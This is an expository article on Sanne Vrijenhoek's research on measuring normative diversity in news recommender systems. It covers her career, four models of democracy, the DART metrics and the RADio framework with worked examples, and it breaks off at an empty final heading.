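# Sanne Vrijenhoek's research on diversity in news recommendations

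## Her career and the problem she works on

Sanne Vrijenhoek is a Dutch computer scientist who studies news recommenders, software that chooses and ranks articles for readers of a news site or app. Most of these systems are designed to get clicks. Vrijenhoek looks for ways to measure whether the chosen articles also inform people and help them take part in a democracy. She did most of this research at the University of Amsterdam, where she wrote her dissertation, *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations* (2026). She continues it at Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica (CWI), the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science.

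### From artificial intelligence to a law faculty

Vrijenhoek began studying artificial intelligence in 2009 and received her master's degree in 2015, she told the podcast Recsperts. She studied at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, according to CWI's *Portrait of Sanne Vrijenhoek, tenure tracker in the Human-Centered Data Analytics group*. The course predated the deep learning boom and combined computing with psychology and philosophy. Her first publication also combined computing with philosophy. *Phil@Scale* (Van Wierst, Vrijenhoek and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that philosophers and computer scientists built together to answer questions about long texts and tested on an 1837 treatise by the Bohemian philosopher Bernard Bolzano.

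She then worked in commercial jobs, including one as a consultant, but didn't stay in any of them. In 2018 she came across what her dissertation calls "the vaguest job description of all time". Natali Helberger, a professor at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, had ideas about what news recommenders could do for a democracy and wanted somebody technical to put them into practice. The post was for one year, didn't include a doctorate, and might not even lead to a publication. Vrijenhoek gave up a permanent contract to take the job, as a research assistant, and eventually stayed seven years.

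In 2019 the SIDN Fund and the Adessium Foundation funded further development of a "diversity toolkit", which the university and the news service of the Dutch broadcaster RTL had developed so that newsrooms could measure how diverse their recommendations were. The team planned to test it inside media companies, but the pandemic dominated the news for so long that they could hardly test their assumptions, Vrijenhoek told Eva de Valk in *Making news recommendations measurably more diverse*. They ran the toolkit on one provider's historical data instead. The project's focus had moved from testing to theory by the time it closed in August 2021, according to the SIDN Fund's *Algorithms for freedom of expression and a well-informed public* (2019). Its main scientific product was the paper *Recommenders with a mission* (2020), by Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues.

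The research grew into a doctorate at the institute and at the AI, Media and Democracy Lab, an interdisciplinary research group in Amsterdam. Helberger was the main supervisor, with Claes de Vreese of the University of Amsterdam and Laura Hollink, who leads CWI's Human-Centered Data Analytics group, as co-supervisors. The defence was set for 1 July 2026 in the university's Aula, according to CWI's *PhD defence Sanne Vrijenhoek (Human Centered Data Analytics group)* (2026). By April 2026 Vrijenhoek had joined Hollink's group as a "tenure tracker", a researcher on the path to a permanent post.

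She has since begun recruiting for CWI's *Postdoc position on normative diversity in news recommendations*, which lists her as the contact. The post lasts up to two years, with applications due by 30 September 2026 and a preferred start on 1 January 2027. Possible projects include a dashboard that a newsroom could use to steer its recommender, and methods for reordering a list to serve several goals at once. According to the advertisement, interest in the field has grown, but "production-ready solutions remain lacking".

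Nearly all of her studies are joint work, and the dissertation lists who did what. Helberger, the communication scientist Judith Möller and Daan Odijk of RTL helped develop the ideas in *Recommenders with a mission*, which proposed five measures of diversity, the DART metrics. Mesut Kaya and Nadia Metoui helped with the method. Gabriel Bénédict worked on every part of RADio, the later framework that puts the five measures into one mathematical form, from the concept to the code and the writing. Mateo Gutierrez Granada also worked on the concept and software, under the supervision of Odijk and Maarten de Rijke. Vrijenhoek and Savvina Daniil conducted and analysed the interviews with Dutch public service media, with support from Jorden Sandel. The legal scholar Max van Drunen led the study of public datasets and did its legal analysis, while Vrijenhoek did the technical part. She ran the workshops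 at the Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet herself, and her three supervisors reviewed and edited the text.

### How a news recommender works

The BBC publishes around 200 items a day. Reading them at one minute each would take more than three hours, and British adults use seven news outlets on average, so the news has to be filtered. Editors used to do all of the filtering, but on many sites a recommender now does part of it.

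The software starts from a pool of candidate articles and tries to put those that will interest the reader as near the top as possible. In its simplest form everyone gets the same result, as with a "related stories" box under an article. Personalised systems traditionally use one of two methods:

- **Content-based recommendation** compares the articles themselves. If a reader has opened several pieces about cycling, the system looks for new articles with similar topics or wording.
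- **Collaborative filtering** compares readers. If people with a similar click history opened an article, the system ranks it higher for this reader too, whatever the article is about.

Many recent systems combine the two in a neural network. They learn mostly from records of what people clicked. Developers typically hide part of that record, have the model predict it, and measure how often it is right. Once the system is live, they check whether clicks go up.

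This is harder for news than for films. Articles go out of date quickly, and most visitors to a news site arrive from a search engine or social media without logging in, so the system knows little about them. Readers can also only click on what the system shows them, so a model that learns from clicks is partly learning from its own earlier choices. Vrijenhoek and colleagues connect this with the common complaint that recommenders serve "more of the same".

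Clicks matter to publishers, who often depend on advertising, and Ekstra Bladet saw a substantial rise in them after it introduced recommenders. But a model's accuracy at predicting clicks doesn't show an editor what kinds of articles it recommends. At Ekstra Bladet, models with similar data, targets and performance picked very different kinds of articles. Vrijenhoek saw the same when she trained standard models on public data from Microsoft's news site. One favoured sport, while another almost always had food and recipes in the top three.

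### Intra-list distance and its limits

Computer scientists noticed long ago that a list can be too monotonous. The standard remedy, which Vrijenhoek traces to a 2011 paper by Vargas and Castells, is to measure how much the items in a list differ from one another. For a recommended list R, the intra-list distance is

ILD(R) = 2 / (|R| × (|R| − 1)) × the sum of d(i, j) over all pairs of items i and j in R

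Here |R| is the number of items and d(i, j) is the distance between two of them. The fraction in front divides by the number of pairs, so the result is the average distance. For news, developers often compute d from the words of the articles, so two texts with the same vocabulary get a distance near 0 and two with no words in common get 1.

In an invented example, two readers get news recommendations on the evening before an election. One gets a football transfer, a celebrity divorce and a cake recipe. These articles have almost nothing in common, so the distances between the three pairs might be 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The intra-list distance is their average, 2.7 / 3 = 0.9. The other reader gets the government's housing plan, the opposition's reply and a report on tenants who would be affected. These articles share many words about rents and building permits, so their distances might be 0.2,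 0.3 and 0.4, which gives the list a score of 0.9 / 3 = 0.3.

The first list is three times as diverse by this measure, but it is of no use to a voter. The second gives two opposing positions and the view of the people affected, but it scores lower because it stays on one subject. A better choice of d, such as one that compares political viewpoints and ignores vocabulary, would help somewhat. The formula still doesn't specify which differences should count or how much difference is enough. It also leaves out everything beyond the list, including what else happened that day, what the newsroom published and what the reader already knew.

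The measure spread because it does not depend on content, so the same formula works for films, music and job candidates. Vrijenhoek complained on the Recsperts podcast that recommender researchers "completely bypassed" decades of social science on what news is for and kept using the general-purpose definition.

### What she means by normative diversity

Vrijenhoek's definition of diversity is normative, meaning that it concerns how things ought to be. She calls a recommendation diverse if it "succeeds in informing the user" and supports that person's role in a democratic society. Diversity is then a means to an end, which recommending dissimilar articles may or may not serve.

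The idea comes largely from Helberger. Vrijenhoek writes in her acknowledgements that without Helberger's vision, the dissertation would have been "a very boring book about topic distances or something". Her work builds on two of Helberger's arguments. The first is that personalisation, which people usually blame for narrowing what readers see, could as easily widen it, since a system that records what somebody has read can also identify what they have missed. The second is that the meaning of "diverse" depends on theories of democracy, which differ on what citizens need from the news. Vrijenhoek's contribution was to turn these ideas into quantities that a computer can calculate.

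In an interview with the University of Amsterdam (2026), Vrijenhoek gives an example of a choice that the definition alone doesn't settle. A recommender could give all political parties equal space, or give the most space to the parties with the most votes. She thinks there is a case for both. The newsroom has to decide which it wants before the engineers can start.

This openness has drawn criticism from two sides. Vrijenhoek told de Valk that political philosophers found the measures too simple for the concepts behind them, while computer scientists tended to call them too vague. I think both groups have a point if the measures were meant to capture democracy in a number, but the measures are easier to defend as a way for a newsroom to check its recommender against a goal it has chosen.

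The definition also concerns what happens to the reader, so no score for a list can show that it has been met. A list may contain every viewpoint and still leave its reader no better informed. CWI's possible projects for the new postdoc include experiments on whether readers' information needs are satisfied, so this part of the programme is still under way.

### Why news organisations and not social media

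When Vrijenhoek's colleagues in the law faculty heard "recommender system", they thought of Facebook or Instagram, and they had some confused conversations with her before either side noticed the misunderstanding. She studies only the systems that news organisations build for their own sites and apps, and she gives several reasons for this in her dissertation.

A social media platform knows a lot about its users but produces no content itself. A news organisation knows little about most visitors but fully controls what it publishes and how good it is. Newsrooms generally have a mission to inform, whereas platforms mainly entertain, with news as a by-product. Newsrooms also try to give a short overview of what matters now, while a feed can go on for as long as the user keeps scrolling. A measure of whether a selection informs people makes most sense where someone is trying to inform them and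 can change the selection.

Vrijenhoek studies recommenders on news sites, which limits the reach of her work. The 2025 Reuters Digital News Report, which she cites, found that people get their news primarily through social media, so even a perfect recommender on a newspaper's site would not affect much of the news they see. Truly personalised news is also still rare on the sites she studies. She told the University of Amsterdam that the app of the Dutch public broadcaster NOS has a "Chosen for you" tab but opens on the general homepage.

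She does not want to replace editors. She thinks newsworthiness is too subtle for present systems to predict, and that a newsroom that relied on them would soon be showing people only entertainment. She would like to see small, checkable additions, such as a section of political views that the reader does not yet know. She is hopeful about personalisation if newsrooms do it well, but says it is very easy to do badly by optimising for clicks and the short term. Smaller newspapers have few people to experiment with anything else, and diversity offers them no clear return on the investment. She sees a role there for universities, which can try out ideas without having to sell advertisements.

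### Building a research community

Vrijenhoek has also tried to change what her fellow computer scientists work on. She thinks much of the research at RecSys, the field's annual conference, is one-sided because it only improves a metric with a slightly different method. In 2023 she and five colleagues started a workshop there called NORMalize, on the norms and values behind recommender systems. The workshop's paper, *NORMalize* (Vrijenhoek, Michiels and colleagues, 2023), announced a lecture on normative thinking and an interactive session for "both the norm-curious and the norm-active". Participants at the first edition in Singapore drew up their own normative framework for a specific case.

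The second NORMalize workshop, in Bari in 2024, accepted six of nine submitted papers. Each paper had three reviewers, at least one from a technical field and one from the social sciences or humanities. In *Report on NORMalize*, Starke, Vrijenhoek and colleagues (2024) also describe four provocative statements that the organisers put to participants, having prepared to argue either side. One was that nobody needs personalised recommenders. The discussion ended close to Vrijenhoek's own position, that editors should keep control of part of a news site because some news has to reach everyone, but personalisation can bring up regional stories that would never make the homepage. Another was that NORMalize should skip a year, since RecSys already had 21 workshops and several covered similar topics. Participants understood the argument but still wanted to keep the workshop, because it was probably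 the only one that had brought other disciplines to the conference. A third edition followed in Prague in September 2025.

Her widest collaboration, *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), covers more than news. Its 21 authors come from universities, civil society and companies including Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC. They include Helberger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, who works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their designers and users intend even though nobody can specify the right action for every case. The group started from four existing lists of values, added to them, and asked about 40 members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit body, to rate the resulting list for different kinds of recommender. The paper collects the values at stake, the conflicts between them and the ways companies currently measure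 and design for them, but it offers no general theory of how to align a recommender.

Vrijenhoek's work on news starts from an argument that Stray and colleagues also make: a rule against promoting false information does not determine which true information a recommender should select. They argue that, because recommenders work by optimising some objective, it may be impossible to build one that avoids the bad without first defining the good.

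## Theory: five measures drawn from four models of democracy

*Recommenders with a mission*, a 2021 conference paper that became the third chapter of the dissertation, starts from Helberger's view that what counts as diverse depends on one's theory of democracy. Vrijenhoek and colleagues describe four such theories, work out what a recommender based on each would show, and propose five measures for checking how close a real system comes to that.

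### Four models of democracy

In *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, Helberger (2019) had already described three of these models in detail and sketched the fourth. The models are easier to compare in an invented case where parliament is debating a higher retirement age and one reader has so far used a news app only to follow cycling.

In the liberal model, citizens vote but may otherwise leave politics to politicians and experts. People know best what they want to read, so the recommender should follow their interests, even if these are mostly cat videos and celebrity news. The media still have to warn about crises and inform people before elections, but a general homepage can do that. The cycling fan would get mostly cycling news, perhaps in increasing depth. Critics call this a filter bubble, a selection that excludes whatever a reader doesn't already like. Helberger thinks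 it could also work as an "expertise bubble" for people who specialise in a subject. She attaches conditions, including respect for privacy and no manipulation.

The participatory model expects citizens to take an active part in politics and to put the common good before their own interests. Under this model, the cycling fan should follow the pension debate too, so the recommender would show it to everyone, but one reader might get a short explainer and another a detailed analysis. It would present the parties' positions roughly in proportion to their support, in a tone that encourages people to get involved.

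Supporters of the deliberative model also want active citizens, but they think people form their opinions through discussion. They therefore want opposing arguments to get equal space, however many people support each one, and the language to be calm and impartial. Personalisation can help with this. If the cycling fan had seen only the government's case, the recommender could show the trade unions' reply next.

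The critical model is based on the objection that the deliberative model's insistence on calm, reasonable debate hides inequality and discourages people who speak differently. A critical recommender would give prominence to people the news usually leaves out, including when they are angry. The cycling fan might see an article in which a cleaner with a ruined back describes what two more years of work would mean. Helberger doubts that normal market conditions would produce such a system, but thinks it could interest civil rights groups or public service media.

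Neither Helberger nor Vrijenhoek and colleagues rank the models, but a newsroom can't satisfy all four. Vrijenhoek's example is whether to give political parties equal or proportional space, which is a choice between the deliberative and the participatory model.

### Five measures

Each measure compares the articles recommended to a reader with what that reader has read before, what other readers are recommended, or all the articles the system could have chosen.

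Calibration measures how closely the recommendations match the reader's history in topic and difficulty. The paper separates the two because a participatory recommender should show readers articles outside their usual topics, but in language that suits them.

Fragmentation measures how much the news differs between readers. The software first groups articles about the same event, so two people who read different reports on the pension debate still share a story. It then compares readers' lists in pairs, giving more weight to the top positions. A score of 0 means complete overlap and 1 means none. Comparing every pair takes a lot of computing, since 100,000 readers form about five billion pairs, so the authors suggest comparing only a sample.

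Activation measures emotional language. A program rates each article from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), and the measure ignores the sign, so a furious article and a jubilant one both count as activating. It then subtracts the average for the pool from the average for the recommended articles and halves the result. A positive score means the system favours more emotional articles.

Representation concerns which viewpoints appear, and the target distribution depends on the model of democracy. Suppose three parties account for 60%, 30% and 10% of the political mentions in the pool. A "reflective" list keeps those shares, and an "equal" list gives each party a third. An "inverse" list gives the smallest party the most, for instance 11%, 22% and 67% respectively. The score is the distance from the target the newsroom has chosen, so 0 is always best. Software had trouble recognising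 opinions at the time, so Vrijenhoek and her co-authors suggested using parties and their spokespeople as a substitute.

Alternative Voices concerns who appears, and specifically how often people from minority or marginalised groups do.

In the table, "low" and "high" refer to the size of the difference for Calibration and Fragmentation, to emotional strength for Activation, and to the presence of minorities for Alternative Voices. A dash means the model sets no target.

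| Measure | What it compares | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (topic) | Topics recommended and topics the reader has read | Low | High | – | – |
| Calibration (complexity) | Difficulty of the recommended articles and of those the reader has read | Low | Low | – | – |
| Fragmentation | News stories recommended to different readers | High | Low | Low | – |
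| Activation | Emotional language in the recommendations and in the pool | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Representation | Viewpoints in the recommendations and in the target distribution | – | Reflective | Equal | Inverse |
| Alternative Voices | Mentions of minority and majority people, relative to the pool | – | Medium | – | High |

The paper's table labels Calibration the other way round, with "high" for a close match. The values here follow the dissertation's later chapters. Two cells are also uncertain. The third chapter sets a medium target for Alternative Voices under the deliberative model, but the later chapters leave that cell blank. The third chapter's text also sets a low target for Fragmentation under the critical model, but none of the tables includes it.

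### Two of the formulas

For Calibration, Vrijenhoek and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard number for how far two distributions differ:

Calibration(r, q) = the sum over all categories c of r(c|u) × log( r(c|u) / q̃(c|u) )

Here r(c|u) is the share of category c in what reader u has read, and q̃(c|u) is its share in the recommendations, adjusted slightly so that it is never zero.

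Suppose a reader's history is 50% politics, 30% sport and 20% culture, while the recommendations are 20% politics, 60% sport and 20% culture. With natural logarithms, politics contributes 0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.2) = 0.46, sport contributes 0.3 × log(0.3 / 0.6) = −0.21, and culture contributes 0. The total score is 0.25; a perfect match would score 0.

The score has no fixed maximum. If politics disappeared from the list and the adjustment put its share at 0.005, politics alone would add 0.5 × log(100) = 2.3 to the score. A few readers with very high scores could distort an average, so the authors take the median over all readers.

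The formula also doesn't account for which topics replace which. Under the participatory model, the score on topics should be high because readers should see more than their own interests. But the list in the example gets its score by replacing politics with sport, which is not the kind of change the model is meant to encourage.

Alternative Voices is a ratio, which the authors adapted from research on fair lending:

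Alternative Voices = (q⁺ / p⁺) / (q⁻ / p⁻)

The letter q stands for mentions in the recommendations and p for mentions in the pool. A plus marks people from a protected group, such as an ethnic minority, and a minus marks everyone else. If the pool contains 200 mentions of people from the protected group and 800 of others, and the recommendations contain 10 and 20 respectively, the score is (10 / 200) / (20 / 800) = 0.05 / 0.025 = 2. Mentions of the protected group reached the recommendations at twice the rate of other mentions.

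A value above 1 therefore means that the protected group is over-represented relative to the pool. Vrijenhoek and colleagues write the reverse in the sentence that explains the formula, and the dissertation repeats the error. In their general description of the measure, they correctly write that a higher score means a larger minority presence.

### From a model to a recommender

The paper proposes three steps for a media company. An invented regional broadcaster could go through them as follows.

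The broadcaster's editors first discuss which model fits its mission and choose the deliberative one because they want to host a fair public debate. They then read the targets from the table, which are low Fragmentation, low Activation and equal Representation. The developers score several algorithms on these measures, including one that picks articles at random. The random algorithm's scores reflect the pool of available articles, so a large difference from them suggests that another algorithm is itself influencing the selection.

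The editors may still change the measures. In an example from the paper, a company picks the deliberative model but finds equal Representation impractical or a poor fit with its mission, so it aims for a good balance of background articles and opinion pieces instead. Vrijenhoek and colleagues accept this because they intend the measures as a starting point for discussion, not as requirements.

The last step is to decide how much accuracy to give up. The paper refers to methods that Spotify researchers used to balance relevance with fairness, but it doesn't recommend a particular balance. The broadcaster could, for example, give every article one score for predicted interest and another for its contribution to equal Representation. A report on a popular political dispute might get 0.9 and 0.2, and an interview with a small party 0.6 and 1.0. If interest counts for 80% of the total, the report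 ranks higher, by 0.76 to 0.68. If it counts for 60%, the interview ranks higher, by 0.76 to 0.62. The broadcaster has to choose the weights because the deliberative model doesn't supply them.

### Objections to the measures

Vrijenhoek and colleagues warn that their measures are open to the "formalism trap", a term from research on fair machine learning for the mistake of thinking that a formula can capture the full meaning of a contested social idea. Scholars have debated political representation for decades, but the measure of that name may only count how often articles mention each party. The researchers say it would be presumptuous to claim more than an approximation, but that developers had neglected these ideas and needed somewhere to start. They want anyone who uses the measures to explain the data, the method and how to interpret the scores. This should prevent some misreadings,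 but it helps less once a newsroom starts to optimise for a score. Vrijenhoek later cites the warning that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

Activation measures emotional wording, which may not move anyone to act. A jubilant report on a cup final can score as high as an angry one about police violence. The protest research the authors cite links action to anger combined with a belief that the group can achieve something, but a sentiment score captures only the emotion. Anger can also make people turn away. The authors call the measure an approximation until research allows a better one. It seems adequate for the deliberative model, which mainly calls for calm language, but much weaker for the critical model, in which news should move readers to challenge the status quo.

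Alternative Voices counts any mention of a person as a voice, so a refugee quoted at length counts the same as a refugee named as a crime suspect. The authors admit this and want later versions to distinguish people who act or speak from people whom others talk about. The software also has to identify who belongs to a minority. Some programs guess ethnicity and gender from names, and studies have found that gender classification programs usually recognise only two genders and so misclassify transgender people. The authors say that any system that promotes certain groups must be open to outside audit. For the formula, they assume that minorities can be identified reliably.

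A biased pool of articles can make a recommender look better than it is. Suppose a newsroom's articles mention 10 people from minorities and 990 others, and the recommendations mention 1 and 99. Alternative Voices is then (1 / 10) / (99 / 990) = 1, a perfect balance, although minorities make up only 1% of the people mentioned. Representation has the same weakness under the participatory model. The authors describe a score of 0 as representative of society, but the formula compares the recommendations with the newsroom's own articles, which may not reflect society. They leave detecting such bias to future work. Vrijenhoek adds in her conclusion that most news organisations have editorial guidelines for monitoring the diversity of what they produce.

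### Is it right to steer readers?

In the dissertation's version of the paper, Vrijenhoek and her co-authors also ask whether it is ethical to steer people towards more diverse news, and at what point this becomes manipulation. They consider the question too large for the paper and leave it open.

Helberger's models conflict on whether a recommender should steer readers. Under the liberal model, a system that influences people against their will endangers democracy, while under the participatory model it is reasonable to nudge a celebrity-news reader towards some political news. A newsroom that drops diversity as a goal still steers readers, because every ranking puts something first, including one that maximises clicks. It can at least tell readers what it promotes and why, which Helberger considers especially important under the participatory and deliberative models.

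Steering could also be gentler. Reuver, Mattis and colleagues (2021) suggest one approach in *Are we human, or are we users?*, a position paper that Vrijenhoek co-wrote. The system would estimate each reader's "latitude of diversity", the range of viewpoints that person will accept, so that it could avoid putting them off. But it would need to know a good deal about readers' political opinions, which creates a privacy problem that a crude recommender doesn't have.

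Marijn Sax, who also co-wrote that paper, thinks the critical model could backfire. Sax (2022), in *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory*, draws on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who argues that democracy can't get rid of conflict and should instead turn enemies into adversaries who accept each other's right to take part. Too much provocative content, for instance about immigration, could turn adversaries back into enemies. A later chapter of the dissertation rules out hate speech and conspiracy theories for a critical recommender, but none of the five measures would detect them, and inverse Representation gives the most space to the least common opinion, regardless of its content.

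### Who should choose the model?

Vrijenhoek and colleagues leave the choice of model of democracy to each media company. There is a good case for this, since editors already make similar choices when they put together a front page. A single standard for all outlets would also let someone else, possibly a government, decide what counts as good news coverage.

But in Helberger's account of participatory democracy, the community should be the final judge of journalism's quality, ahead of the market and the newsroom, so a publisher that adopts this model without consulting anyone has already departed from it.

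Commercial pressure also favours the liberal model. According to Vrijenhoek, most current recommenders already follow it inadvertently, so a publisher could adopt it and change nothing. Its scores would probably look fine, because under the table a liberal recommender only has to match each reader's interests closely and may have high Fragmentation. The table leaves out Helberger's conditions about privacy and manipulation. If most commercial publishers chose the liberal model, the other three would depend largely on public service media and non-profit groups. Leaving the choice to publishers therefore means that newsrooms still have to settle the normative question of which model to follow.

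In her conclusion, Vrijenhoek responds to a related criticism from Munn, who calls AI ethics principles "meaningless" because companies can define them to suit their own interests. She concedes that this applies to her measures too, but replies that a company can't define a measure without stating what it cares about and how it will check for it. Outsiders can then examine that description even if they never see the code. This is an advantage over a vague promise of diversity, but only if the company publishes the description, which the three steps don't require. Sax points out that outsiders often can't see who in a news organisation made which decision, so they don't know whom to challenge.

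Readers have had little say so far. Vrijenhoek agrees that future work must involve them, but thinks newsrooms should first define the options. Editors are trained to balance the news, whereas several studies she cites found that readers struggled to tell diversified recommendations from ordinary ones and hardly used the controls they had. These findings are a good reason not to leave each reader to assemble a balanced selection alone. But they don't show that editors should choose the model of democracy, since training in news selection gives editors no special authority over political values.

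## Experiments: testing the measures on algorithms and readers

Scores from the five formulas in *Recommenders with a mission* were hard to compare. Activation ranged from −1 to 1 and Calibration from 0 with no upper limit, so an editor couldn't tell whether 0.4 was a large score without knowing which measure it came from. Most of the formulas also ignored the order of the list, although readers are far more likely to see the first article than the tenth. In 2022 Vrijenhoek and three colleagues published RADio, which puts all five measures on a scale from 0 to 1. Their extended journal version became the fourth chapter of the dissertation.

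### One formula for five measures

To build a measure in RADio, a newsroom answers three questions:

- Which feature of the articles matters, for example their topic or the parties they mention?
- What is the context distribution, meaning what should the software compare the recommendations with?
- Should the difference between the two be high or low?

For topic Calibration, the feature is the topic and the context is the reader's history. A newsroom that follows the liberal model would want a low score.

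The formula itself is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

D(P, Q) = √( ½ × the sum over all x of [ P(x) × log₂( P(x) / M(x) ) + Q(x) × log₂( Q(x) / M(x) ) ] )

P(x) is the share of feature x in the context, Q(x) is its share in the recommendations, and M(x) is the average of the two. The Kullback-Leibler divergence in the first version of Calibration compares P and Q directly, so swapping them changes the result. The Jensen-Shannon version compares each with M, so the order doesn't matter and the score can't exceed 1. The square root makes the score a distance in the mathematical sense, which means that the distance between two distributions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. As in the first version, a slight adjustment avoids dividing by zero.

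To account for order, RADio gives the article in position r a weight of 1/r, so the first counts fully, the second for a half and the third for a third. The shares in Q are shares of the total weight. In a list of ten, the first article carries 34% of it. The researchers considered a gentler discount common in search engines, but preferred 1/r because visitors to a news site look at only a small fraction of the articles. They weight a reader's history in the same way, with the most recent articles first. The pool of available articles has no order, so it gets no weights.

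### What the score can and can't distinguish

Suppose half of the political mentions in a newsroom's pool are of party A and half are of party B, so P is 0.5 for each. A reader gets three articles, about A, A and B in that order. Without weights, Q is 0.67 for A and 0.33 for B, and the midpoint M is 0.58 and 0.42. The two terms for P add up to 0.020 and the two for Q to 0.021. Half of their total is 0.021, and the square root of that is 0.14.

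With rank weights, party A's share of the list becomes (1 + ½) / (1 + ½ + ⅓) = 0.82, and the score rises to 0.29. If the article about party B moves to the top, party B's share becomes 0.55, and the score drops to 0.04. An unweighted measure would give both lists a score of 0.14 because they contain the same three articles.

A list with only party A would score 0.56. The score can reach 1 only if the list and its context have nothing in common, which can't happen when the list comes from the pool it is compared with.

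Scores on the common scale no longer show the direction of a difference. Suppose 20% of the people mentioned in the pool belong to minorities. A list that mentions none of them and a list in which they make up 57% both score 0.33 on Alternative Voices. The older formula, a ratio, would give these lists 0 and 5.3. This is a serious problem for the critical model, where a high score is the goal, because a recommender could reach one by removing minorities altogether. A newsroom would also have to look at the underlying shares.

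### Four neural recommenders on MIND

The researchers tested RADio on MIND, Microsoft's public record of clicks on MSN News in late 2019. They used four neural recommenders that learn to predict clicks (LSTUR, NAML, NPA and NRMS) and two baselines, one that ranks articles by popularity and one that picks them at random.

The table gives the rank-weighted results for the top ten articles. A higher score means a larger difference from the context, which may be good or bad depending on the newsroom's goal. The last two rows are conventional measures: NDCG, which is higher when the articles people clicked are nearer the top, and intra-list distance.

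| Measure | Neural recommenders | Popularity | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (topic) | 0.57–0.58 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Calibration (complexity) | 0.35–0.36 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Fragmentation | 0.88–0.90 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Activation | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Representation | 0.12–0.14 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Alternative Voices | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| NDCG | 0.41–0.42 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Intra-list distance | 0.98–0.99 | 0.92 | – |

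The neural systems matched readers' usual topics better than either baseline, as expected of models that learn from clicks. They scored nearly the same as each other on every measure, but they may still have recommended different articles, because two lists can differ from a reader's history by the same amount in different ways.

Fragmentation was high for every algorithm, even the popularity baseline, which scored 0.89 although it should give readers much the same stories. This is probably because each algorithm only reordered the articles that MSN had already chosen to show each reader. If two readers had been shown different articles, no reordering could give them a story in common. Much of the baseline's score may therefore reflect MSN's selection.

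The team repeated the test with the Kullback-Leibler divergence and reported that it ranked the algorithms in the same order. The rankings are nearly the same, but on Representation the popularity baseline moves from third-lowest to lowest.

### Why the random lists scored highest

The random lists had the highest divergence on every measure, even though on average they mirrored the pool they came from, as a random selection should. In the random lists for the validation data, sport took up 16.3% of the top five places, exactly its share of the articles readers had been shown.

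RADio, however, scores each list separately and then averages the scores. Suppose the software draws lists of two articles at random from a large pool that is half party A and half party B. A quarter of the lists will be all A, a quarter all B, and half will have one of each. Without rank weights, the one-party lists score 0.56 and the mixed lists 0, so the average is 0.28, although the lists together contain both parties equally. The scores are never negative, so a list with too much of A can't cancel out one with too much of B. Rank weights strengthen the effect, since a few articles at the top then account for most of the score.

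But this happens with any short list, so it doesn't explain why random lists scored twice as high on Representation as the others. The popularity baseline often had to choose at random too, because many articles in MIND have only one recorded click or none, and it predicted clicks no better than the random baseline. Yet its Representation score was only 0.13. According to a footnote in the chapter, the random selection took place later in the software pipeline, which also prevented the team from calculating its intra-list distance. The gap therefore probably comes at least partly from how they drew the random lists.

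*Recommenders with a mission* had advised newsrooms to compare their algorithms with a random one to see how much each influences the selection. These results make that harder, because a newsroom would first have to check that the random lists are the same length as the other algorithms' lists and drawn from the same candidates.

The chapter also gives an example of how a newsroom could misread the scores. A media company wants a small section called "A different perspective", based on the critical model, so it looks for high Representation and Alternative Voices scores. The random recommender scores best on both, but Vrijenhoek and her co-authors say it would not suit the purpose. They suggest that developers adjust the algorithms or optimise them for these measures.

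### How design choices change Calibration

A newsroom still has many decisions to make once the formula is fixed. The researchers showed this with topic Calibration, which needs only the category labels that come with MIND. They used the six days of training data because the validation data covered a single day, and one day's news can be unusual. Sport received 12.5% of clicks in the training data but 24.6% on the validation day. The models had already learned from the training clicks, so the experiment tested the measure, not the algorithms.

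The level of detail in the categories had the largest effect. The average score was around 0.6 with broad categories such as "sports" and around 0.8 with subcategories, which separate American football from baseball. Baseball news recommended to a football fan matches the fan's interests under the broad categories but not under the subcategories.

The scores also depend on which reading history is used. MIND records one fixed history per reader, so the team simulated a growing one by adding each new click. Scores became slightly lower and mostly steadier, partly because the models had been trained to predict those same clicks. Readers with longer histories also tended to get lower scores, so a newsroom with many new visitors could look worse than one with loyal subscribers, even if both used the same algorithm.

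In another version, the team counted everything a reader had been recommended so far, since a single list has little room for variety. The neural systems' scores then fell over time by 0.06 on average. The random recommender's scores also fell, by 0.03, even though it learned nothing about readers. A longer list is more likely to include the smaller categories, and the formula penalises a list heavily for leaving them out.

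An average can also hide readers for whom the system consistently fails. The team therefore plotted each reader's mean score, which would let a newsroom find these readers and check whether they have something in common.

Some limits come from the formula, which treats all categories as equally different. Replacing one left-wing party with another therefore counts as much as replacing it with a far-right party. Continuous values such as emotional strength have to be sorted into bins, so two nearly equal values can end up in different ones. A biased pool of articles is also a problem, and the authors suggest comparing recommendations with something external, such as other outlets' articles or the distribution of parties in government.

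### Weak points in the text analysis

MIND lacks most of the labels the measures need, so the researchers built a pipeline of language-processing programs to add them. It scores each article's reading difficulty and emotional tone, and groups articles about the same event within a three-day window. It then finds the names of people, organisations and places, and looks them up in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, to identify politicians and parties.

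Nobody had labelled the articles by hand, so the authors had nothing to check the pipeline's output against and say they can't determine its quality. They also found that measures with simple inputs, such as topic Calibration, separated the algorithms clearly, while those that needed more complicated text analysis did not. That could mean the algorithms treat political viewpoints alike, or that the software is too inaccurate to detect a difference.

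Alternative Voices is the measure with the weakest input. The pipeline counts someone as a "minority voice" if it recognises a person's name but can't link it to a Wikipedia page. An unknown white man would therefore count as a minority voice, while Barack Obama would count as part of the majority. The rule is only a rough measure of fame, because a well-known person also counts as a minority voice if the software fails to match their name. Most articles contained no minority voices by this definition. The scores of 0.03 to 0.07 are therefore almost useless for judging how the algorithms treat marginalised groups.

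The authors call the pipeline an imperfect approximation and suggest that editors help evaluate future versions. Their main contribution is the formula, which would work equally well with better labels. But a newsroom that runs the published code unchanged would get a number that looks precise but doesn't measure what it is meant to.

### Later work on algorithms

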